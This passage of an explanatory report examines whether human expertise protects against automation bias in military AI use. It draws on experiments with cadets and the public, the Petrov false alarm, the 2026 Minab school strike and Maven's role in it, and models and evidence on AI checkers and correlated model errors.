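Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's summary tables give overall figures about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures.

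In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of cases and civilians in 9.0 percent. The totals used to calculate those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

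They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of cases, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. The figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in military decisions and in AI probably helped, but say they cannot definitively prove it. They did not assign anyone to be trained, and the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. More of the cadets were men, they received a little course credit, and they took the survey three years after the civilians, when many more people had used AI.

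The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups, and those scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and nobody in the experiment was an expert at recognising aircraft, so the results are weak evidence about whether skill matters or explains the cadets' advantage.

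The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as untested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. But both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to an official assurance that was in this case worthless. Trusting such assurances would help them in a headquarters only if the tests behind them were sound.

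### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from the study in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz, their exposure to the subject, and their experience with programming and AI products.

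People with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving advice from an AI. The chance was 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them defer to it more. But the study compared different people at one point in time and did not test the effect of teaching them about AI. It also had few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

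Practice scores mattered more here than in the West Point comparison. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. This is some evidence that people who are good at a task rely less on a machine, but it does not show that they are better at telling good advice from bad.

Knowledge of AI may partly make up for weak skill. Among people who did worst in practice, accuracy after AI advice rose with their AI background, from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. An officer who knows little about aircraft might still benefit from knowing when software tends to be right, but would depend on the software's record and could not tell why a particular answer was wrong.

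### Officers and intelligence staff

Studies of serving military personnel have found more suspicion of AI than deference to it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

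*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same work, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

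The result challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But soldiers who are reluctant to approve strikes may not be good at finding errors, because someone who distrusts all software will reject sound target files along with flawed ones. The extra detail may have had an effect because people used it to check the recommendation, or because a fuller file looked more convincing. An experiment would have to plant known errors in the files to distinguish these possibilities.

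Distrusting automation can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew disregarded correct output from its combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Sometimes the right procedure is not to intervene. Perry World House describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

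The most direct study of expertise comes from the intelligence agencies. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) tested experimentally how people use an AI's recommendations. Participants who rated themselves as non-experts were significantly more likely to accept the advice when its format kept changing. Self-rated experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. Experienced professionals became more accurate when the AI explained more, and also when they could choose the level of explanation, regardless of which level they chose.

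This fits the idea that people with less expertise are easier to sway, even by irrelevant features such as layout. But the evidence is limited because people who call themselves experts may only be more confident. Hood also found that participants thought they relied more on an AI that explained more, but they did not.

That finding is a reason for caution about surveys that ask officers how much they trust AI. Such surveys can show what makes officers say they trust a system, but not whether those officers would notice its mistakes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a survey with nearly 100 usable responses and says they do not represent the US military.

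### Experts follow bad advice too

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals and persists despite training and instructions.

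The review is the best evidence against a simple link between expertise and good checking. An armed force could keep all its experts, and they could still approve bad plans. But although the review found that experts are susceptible, they may be less susceptible than novices, and even a modest difference would matter to a force that reviews thousands of targets.

The review also gives a reason to doubt that the West Point result would hold in a headquarters. The cadets had only one task, whereas a staff officer may be answering messages and preparing a briefing when the software's output needs approval. Real software is also right far more often than the adviser in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

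More recent civilian research also suggests that warning people about a biased AI does not help them avoid its effects, according to *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), a column for scientists. Generative AI may be harder to resist than older aids because it gives arguments for its answers. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to assessments that sound authoritative, though this is an argument, not an experimental result.

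Chess provides some evidence on the other side. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a study in which an AI either recommended a move or only signalled that a position deserved attention. For expert players, the signal alone gave more than 70 percent of the benefit of a recommended move. Novices gained less from it because they still had to find the move themselves. The study shows that a warning such as "check this file" is more useful to someone who knows what to check. Players also tended to play worse after following a recommendation, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. The study does not show whether experts would have caught bad advice, because the AI's advice was highly accurate.

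### Why expertise may be necessary but not enough

Experts need time to use what they know. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. The experiment can't separate those two effects. A planner may know that a Navy fighter can't refuel from a boom but fail to think of it in the few seconds left for the tanker schedule.

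Experts also need access to evidence the machine hasn't filtered. In some of the harder aircraft rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from their error analysis because participants could not confirm the answer for themselves. Patriot crews had a similar problem, and so would an experienced analyst who sees only a summary and can't open the original image to check its date.

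Fear of career damage can discourage people from acting on doubts about AI output. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at an Army leadership centre, argues in a piece for the Modern War Institute that commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look negligent, while those who followed an AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. The incentive is plausible, but Hay does not measure how often it changes a decision. It could also reverse if investigators began to punish officers for accepting a machine's advice without checking it.

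Colleagues can make it easier or harder to object. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues followed wrong cues more often than crews using paper checklists, and talked less among themselves before deciding. If staff officers behave similarly, a headquarters with ten experts could get less checking than that number suggests.

An article in War on the Rocks argues more broadly that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether officers exercise judgement as a duty or treat it as "friction to be minimized". An officer evaluated on how many targets the section processes will learn to treat it as friction. Sometimes commanders have decided in advance what level of confidence to accept. Early reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza.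 Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level commanders had chosen. If so, a more expert operator could have changed little without challenging the rules of engagement.

### What did Petrov know?

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. He had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

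In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He was an engineer who had helped write the system's operating instructions, and he knew it was new and did not fully trust it. The ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing, although it was too early for them to rule out an attack.

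He knew enough about nuclear strategy to find the alarm odd, and enough about the satellites to think it could be wrong. Either kind of knowledge might have been too little by itself. An officer who knew only about nuclear strategy might have trusted the satellites over their own sense of what was likely, while one who knew only that the satellites were unreliable would have had no particular reason to reject this alarm and not the next.

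He was also free to disagree with the warning, because his job was to assess it and he could report a malfunction without anyone's permission. His career did not benefit, though, and he said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm.

Petrov's case proves very little about expertise in general. Nobody tested other officers with the same alarm, so we don't know whether a less knowledgeable one would have decided differently. Petrov described his reasons years afterwards, when he knew he had been right, and he admitted that he had been far from certain. His reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at Soviet commanders. Other officers may have rejected a machine's warning for equally good reasons and been wrong, but people retell Petrov's story because it ended well.

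### Subject knowledge, tool knowledge and room to disagree

Most of the experiments measure people's knowledge of the AI tool or their trust in it, but the loss of military expertise is mainly a loss of subject knowledge. A force could respond to the studies by teaching everyone about AI, but that would not replace the lost subject knowledge.

Stopping a bad plan takes both the knowledge to notice the flaw and the freedom to object. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 flawed plans, notices the flaw in 60 and objects to half of those. The review stops 30 bad plans. If more practice raises the number noticed to 80, it stops 40. If better rules instead lead the reviewer to object to 80 percent of the original 60, it stops 48 with no improvement in skill.

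For some headquarters, then, giving people time and permission to object may be the most effective first step. But it can't replace skill. If the same reviewer falls out of practice and notices only 20 flaws, they can stop at most 20 bad plans, however free they are to object.

These remedies also take very different amounts of time. A single order from a commander can change who may halt a strike, and a course can teach the known weaknesses of a piece of software in a few weeks. But a planner needs years to develop the expertise to notice the wrong tanker.

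## What does the Minab school strike show about missing checkers?

Noticing the mistake that led the US to hit a school in Iran with missiles probably took far less expertise than noticing the wrong tanker. A satellite image from 2018 showed a soccer pitch and playground markings at the site. An American analyst saw the changes in 2019, but in 2026 the military's main database still listed the building as part of a naval base. By then most of the staff who reviewed targets for danger to civilians had lost their posts. The strike is good evidence of what can happen when the people who could check a target are absent or not heard, but it tells us little about whether skills are fading.

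### The strike and the death toll

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026), an NPR report, adds that the attack also hit a public health clinic, which had been behind its own wall only since about 2024. If the clinic was hit by the same kind of mistake, correcting the school's entry would not have prevented the strike on the clinic.

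The most detailed death toll is the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, though many reports call the school a girls' school. The other figures below come from Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026), Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

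| Origin of the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times in March | At least 175 | Not specified |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| UN communication in July, citing information received | At least 168 | Not specified |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Minab prosecutor's final count | 156 | 120 |

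The death tolls given by the UN mission and the prosecutor differ by only one, so the true total is probably close to them, although both tolls may be based on the same Iranian records.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by 26 November. Crust News cites an October Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the inquiry until after the midterm elections, although it had been nearly complete for months. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

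Almost everything known about how the school became a target therefore comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises it at length. The headline overstates the findings, which list reliance on AI alongside old intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts.

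### From an old label to a strike

The error began in the records of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labelled the school building a legitimate target. Just Security traces that label to when the building belonged to the base. A wall went up between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, but the label did not change. Central Command officers later used the agency's data to set the coordinates for the strike.

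The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019, seven years before the strike, recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. The correction never reached the people who built the target list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found.

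Commanders had another chance to catch the error shortly before the war. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, and Common Dreams quotes messages saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

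These warnings seem to have covered many targets and to have concerned only the age of the intelligence. A commander who read one would have learned that the intelligence was old, but not that the building was now a school.

Staff then prepared the first day's list with the Maven Smart System, which reduced hours of work to minutes. They had little time, because the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February. According to Bloomberg's sources, some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They were treating it as an automated checker, but it did not flag the Minab file. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike.

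The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are not fully consistent. If the targeting platform warned that files were old, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to do so. The warnings may have appeared in a different system, or senior commanders may have dismissed them while junior staff assumed that a file without a flag was sound. The difference matters because a rule against skipping warnings would address the commanders' decision, but staff who misunderstood Maven needed to know what it did not check.

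### What the civilian-protection staff did

After a series of deadly strikes on civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration then set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response initiative, which included the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. According to NPR, the initiative's teams helped commanders plan strikes and made sure targets were military. They also helped draw up "no strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites, reported where civilians were concentrated, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons.

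Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department, according to Bloomberg. Central Command's team reportedly went from ten people to one. Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied that only one person was assigned to the mission but would not give details, TribLIVE reports. The disagreement may be partly about whom to count. The official who spoke to NPR said military commands were paying from their own budgets for analysts to do work the Pentagon had once planned centrally.

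A former Pentagon official told TribLIVE that people in the department knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, and that work on updating it stopped after the cuts.

The fewer reviewers a command has, the longer it takes to act on a warning. Suppose a command has to re-vet 1,000 old target files at half an hour each, or 500 hours of work. Ten people working 12 hours a day would finish in just over four days, but one person would need about six weeks. Other analysts could help, and a command could do much of the work before a war. Still, a commander with one reviewer may see no practical way to heed a warning that a commander with ten could handle with a short delay.

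The full team might not have saved the school. The database was already wrong while the initiative was at full strength, and nobody corrected it. But reviewing one target is a much smaller job than correcting a whole database, and anyone who compared this file with a recent commercial image could have seen the playground. A full team would probably have improved the odds a good deal. The Pentagon would have to publish how often its civilian-protection staff caught such errors before anyone could say by how much.

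### Abolished posts and faded skill

Central Command's ability to catch this kind of error fell as soon as nine of the team's ten members left. It could have recovered almost as quickly if the command had brought them back, because they still knew how to recognise a school. Skill decay, by contrast, would have happened gradually while all ten were still in their posts. None of the reporting on Minab suggests that the remaining staff had become worse at reading images or building target files.

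The distinction becomes less clear over time. Former staff take other jobs and fall out of practice, and a single remaining specialist has little time to train successors. If the posts stay empty for several years, the Pentagon may have to rebuild the skill as well as fund them.

Automation did not abolish the posts either. Hegseth criticised "stupid rules of engagement" at a press conference soon after the war began, and Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law at Yale, told NPR that the Pentagon had given civilian protection a lower priority "at every level". Nothing in the reporting suggests that the Pentagon thought Maven could do the teams' work. But Maven helped staff propose more targets per day, while the cuts left fewer people to question those targets.

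### Weighing the explanations

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake in wartime. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who study satellite photos and build target lists before a war, and argued that AI would probably not have missed the school. The Washington Post's reporting, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list.

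Old data is the only cause that appears in all of these accounts. The label was probably out of date before Project Maven began in 2017. A Revolutionary Guard naval base would also have been an obvious target in any war with Iran, so planners working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake.

Semafor's account is harder to reconcile with the analyst's note, which came to light later and shows that at least one person had recognised the school. The claim that AI would have done better is also doubtful for the software in use at the time, because Maven handled the file without flagging a problem.

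Old data does not fully explain the strike. Any large database contains outdated entries, which is one reason armed forces verify targets before they strike. Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is military. It also says that US forces had improved their practice in recent years by using several sources of intelligence and teams who advised on the civilian surroundings. According to Crust News, the UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

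The staff who waited for Maven to flag old intelligence may have shown automation bias, or they may have misunderstood the product. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may accurately describe what Maven was built to do, but it also supports the investigators' point that staff relied on a function the software did not have. An hour of training on what Maven did not check might have helped.

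More reviewers might not have been enough, mainly because commanders who overrode an alert could also have overridden a civilian-harm adviser. But an adviser could have told them that this building was a school, which is much harder to dismiss than a notice that a file is old. An alert that applies to hundreds of targets gives no specific reason to hold off striking any one of them.

If CNN's sources are right, the decision to bypass the warnings was probably the most important mistake in the final weeks before the strike, because re-vetting the file would have led someone to look at a newer image. The shortage of reviewers made that decision more tempting and removed another chance to catch the error. Misplaced trust in Maven probably mattered less, and there is less evidence for it. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear,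 which is still a fair summary. The published inquiry could change this ranking, particularly if it shows who saw the warnings and how many targets they covered.

### Human approval

Retired General David Petraeus said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. His view is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven recommended the site and people decided whether to attack it. In March, Admiral Cooper had promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes both this promise and his next sentence, in which he said that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

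Both men are probably right about who decides, but human approval did not protect the school. The person who approved the attack may have had only a file that listed the building as military, and little time to check anything else.

Witnesses made a similar argument to members of Congress on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing on military AI and human rights listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses listed there included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

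Feldstein also made the point about time to O'Connor, and added that a design flaw can have outsized effects because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence into recommendations. A system that does not check the age of intelligence will pass every old file it handles, whereas a tired analyst may overlook the age of one.

### The review that nobody ordered

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic matters such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports that the first two stages, finished within a week of the Minab strike, indicated American responsibility, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. Sources told CNN that this was unprecedented for such a noteworthy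 strike.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the incident plainly needed an independent inquiry, which was meant to replace the third stage and could not run alongside it. One of CNN's other sources said both could have gone ahead. The general who led the inquiry reported to Central Command in April. Meanwhile, the command let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews, although the sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes.

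Analysts often don't learn that they were wrong. The mistake at Minab was publicly known, but the staff who could have learned most from the details still did not receive them.

Analysts may also have grown more reluctant to deliver bad news. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. CNN's source linked the handling of the Minab strike to that episode and said leaders did not want to repeat it.

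Larry Lewis founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the research organisation CNA and has advised the US government on civilian harm. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors faster. The Minab error became known because it killed so many children. Without routine reviews, nobody can estimate how many of the war's other target files were wrong.

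### What Central Command changed

Central Command responded to the strike by tightening its procedures and using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more publicly available information and has strengthened how it refreshes planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

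Some of this fits the failure well. An automated checker can easily test the age of an image. Public information might have revealed the school, since commercial satellites had photographed it. Lewis says militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. In this case, the military seems to have asked only after the strike.

A better warning would not have helped commanders who were prepared to bypass the existing ones. Someone also has to investigate each new flag by finding recent evidence and deciding what the building is now used for. The reported changes do not include restoring the civilian-harm posts. If Maven flags 200 of 1,000 targets and the staff have time to investigate only 50, commanders will have to delay the other 150 or approve them with the doubts unresolved.

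Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases by itself. An analyst could use the new tools to recognise a school and remove it from today's target list while the main database still labelled it a barracks. Unless someone also corrected that entry, the next team to build a list could start from the same error, as happened after 2019.

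## How much human expertise is needed if other machines can also check?

After the Minab strike, Central Command had Maven start checking the intelligence behind its own target files. If software can find the errors that people used to find, an armed force could keep fewer experts. How many fewer depends on whether the checking software makes different mistakes from the software it checks, and on how the force would manage if the checker failed. In a war, an enemy may be able to choose when that happens. AI reviewers now catch most of the errors in some tests on code and mathematics, but AI models tend to miss the same errors, so a second model usually adds less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

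### Scoring people and machines on one scale

An officer who rejects every plan will catch every bad one, so a fair score has to count false alarms too. The detection index, written d', does this:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed plans the officer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans the officer flags. The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645.

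Suppose an officer flags 50 of 100 flawed plans and 5 of 100 sound ones. The officer's d', which measures how well someone tells flawed plans from sound ones, is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. A colleague who flags 80 of the flawed plans and 35 of the sound ones catches more errors but has a d' of only 1.23.

Gan and Gan use this index to model how much skill an organisation needs in reserve. Their reviewers draw on baseline evidence that people without specialist training could also use, on their own trained skill, and on an automated checker. When these sources are independent, their squared d' values add up:

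d'² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker

In one example, the baseline is 0.25 and human skill is 2.46, for a total of 2.71. The square root of the total, d', is about 1.645, so people working alone catch 50 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. An independent checker adds 6.25, which raises the total to 8.96 and d' to 2.99, and the same people then catch 91.1 percent. To catch 90 percent without a checker, they would need skill of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

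How much an AI checker improves detection depends on how independent it is of the planning software. If it has the same blind spots and accepts every flawed plan the software produces, detection stays at 50 percent. The checker could still score well in a test on errors that people made.

### How a good checker can weaken the reserve

Extra human skill makes less difference when the checker is better. With no checker, one more unit of skill raises detection in the example from 50 to 61 percent. With the checker worth 6.25, it raises detection from 91.1 to about 93.5 percent, and with a checker worth 16, the gain is about a tenth of a percentage point. Training costs the same in each case, so an organisation that buys a better checker has a reason to train less.

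Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each loses 15 percent of its skill per period and can pay for practice and training to rebuild it. The checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time, mostly in long spells. The organisations know that skill fades, bear the full harm from the errors they miss, and choose whatever costs them least overall.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
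|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the checker (d'²) | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | None |
| Human skill (d'²) | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

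When the best machine checker fails after a long period of working, its owner's staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with the 12.6 percent that people with no specialist training would catch.

These results come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured a real organisation in this position. The direction of the result is more credible than the numbers. The recovery figures are probably optimistic for military work, because new training in the simulation takes effect in the next period.

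The organisation with the best checker is also making a sensible choice by its own standards. Averaged over good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker, and its costs are less than half as high. A software company might be happy with that result. But the misses are concentrated in outages, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker.

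An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. If it has the middle checker and bears 30 percent of the harm, it keeps a skill level of 0.57 and catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails. This case may describe a military command better than the main simulation, because civilians bear most of the harm when a command strikes the wrong building.

The result can fail if reviewers are allowed almost no false alarms, which in this model means a rate below about 2.3 percent. Reviewers then need strong evidence before they object. A hint from the checker and a reviewer's own doubt might each be too weak alone but strong enough together, so a better checker could make human skill more valuable. This happens only where reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors. A checker that could find half of the errors with only the baseline evidence would still reduce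 the incentive to keep skill.

Skill can also become more valuable if a tool gives experts something to interpret, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the chess study, experts gained more than novices from a bare signal that a position deserved attention. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave online workers the sources an AI had found for a factual claim. The sources improved the workers' accuracy at first but made no significant difference once they had more practice. That result is closer to the pattern Gan and Gan assume, although the workers were not experts.

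### Making the skill last until help arrives

A force also needs enough skill to last until new training takes effect. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 to meet its detection target and loses 10 percent of its skill each period. Suppose also that training starts on the day the checker fails and takes effect four periods later. If the force starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, below the target in each. To still have 1 in the last period before the training takes effect, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

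In general, the starting skill must equal the required skill divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of skill retained each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect.

The 37 percent margin is in units of squared d', so it does not mean that a force needs 37 percent more people. The effect on detection is also smaller than 37 percent. Staff who catch 50 percent of errors on the first day would catch about 41 percent by the fourth period. To stay at 50 percent or above throughout, they would have to start at about 60 percent.

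The lag matters a lot when experts take years to train. If training a replacement took 12 years and skill faded by 10 percent a year, the formula would require 1/0.9¹¹, or about 3.2 times the basic need. No force is likely to hold a reserve that large, but it would not have to if trainees were already due to qualify, because Gan and Gan count people in training towards the reserve. The staff would also regain some skill by working without the checker. In an outage of days or weeks, skill hardly has time to fade, so how well people can check on the first day matters most.

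### What AI reviewers can already do

Much of this reserve would be unnecessary if another AI could take over when one checker failed, or catch errors the first one missed. Recent evidence makes this a serious possibility.

In late 2025, *FLAWS* (2025) tested AI models on 713 errors planted in scientific papers. The best model, GPT-5, identified 39.1 percent, even when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. By June 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on a different test. The tool divides a paper into parts, spends more computing power on the difficult ones and combines the findings. It found 26 of 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers, while a single query to the same model found 16.

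Those 29 errors were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. The trials on unpublished papers are more convincing. Google offered the tool to expert authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. Among those who answered a survey, 11.6 percent at the theory conference and 35.4 percent at the machine learning conference said it had found a substantial gap in their theoretical results that they had missed.

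The best test of checking under realistic conditions comes from software security. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes to programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The projects had accepted all of these changes, though each introduced a security flaw. Eight AI models reviewed the changes without being told what was wrong. The best model found and correctly explained 78.1 percent of the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0 percent, taking an average of 1.4 minutes and costing 44 cents per change. Few organisations could get an expert to read a change for that price.

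AI can also help a small group of people check more material. The Google DeepMind fact-checking AI that Jain and colleagues studied was right about 87.7 percent of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for the average online worker. But it did worse than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. People rated only those sentences, about 15 percent of the total, using sources the AI had found, while the AI rated the other 1,638. The combined accuracy was 91.3 percent.

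This seems like a promising design for a headquarters, but no person would have looked at the sentences where the AI was confident. Based on the published accuracy figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on those sentences.

People also still had to sort the AI's findings. Only 56 percent of the theory authors and 65 percent of the machine learning authors said the paper tool's comments were mostly or entirely grounded in fact. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said in February 2026 that his project had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools. But *Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes a talk in which he said such tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

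Checking a refuelling plan is a lot like checking code, because the rules are known and the plan usually contains the necessary facts. AI reviewers could probably replace most human checking in that kind of work. Checking a target file is different because the file may not include the fact that matters, such as the presence of a new school.

### Models that miss the same errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic of two AI systems that judge the same claims. Suppose one wrongly accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim in 0.5 percent of cases. If the better system errs only where the other does, the figure is 5 percent, ten times as high. In between, it depends on the correlation between their errors, written ρ:

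shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

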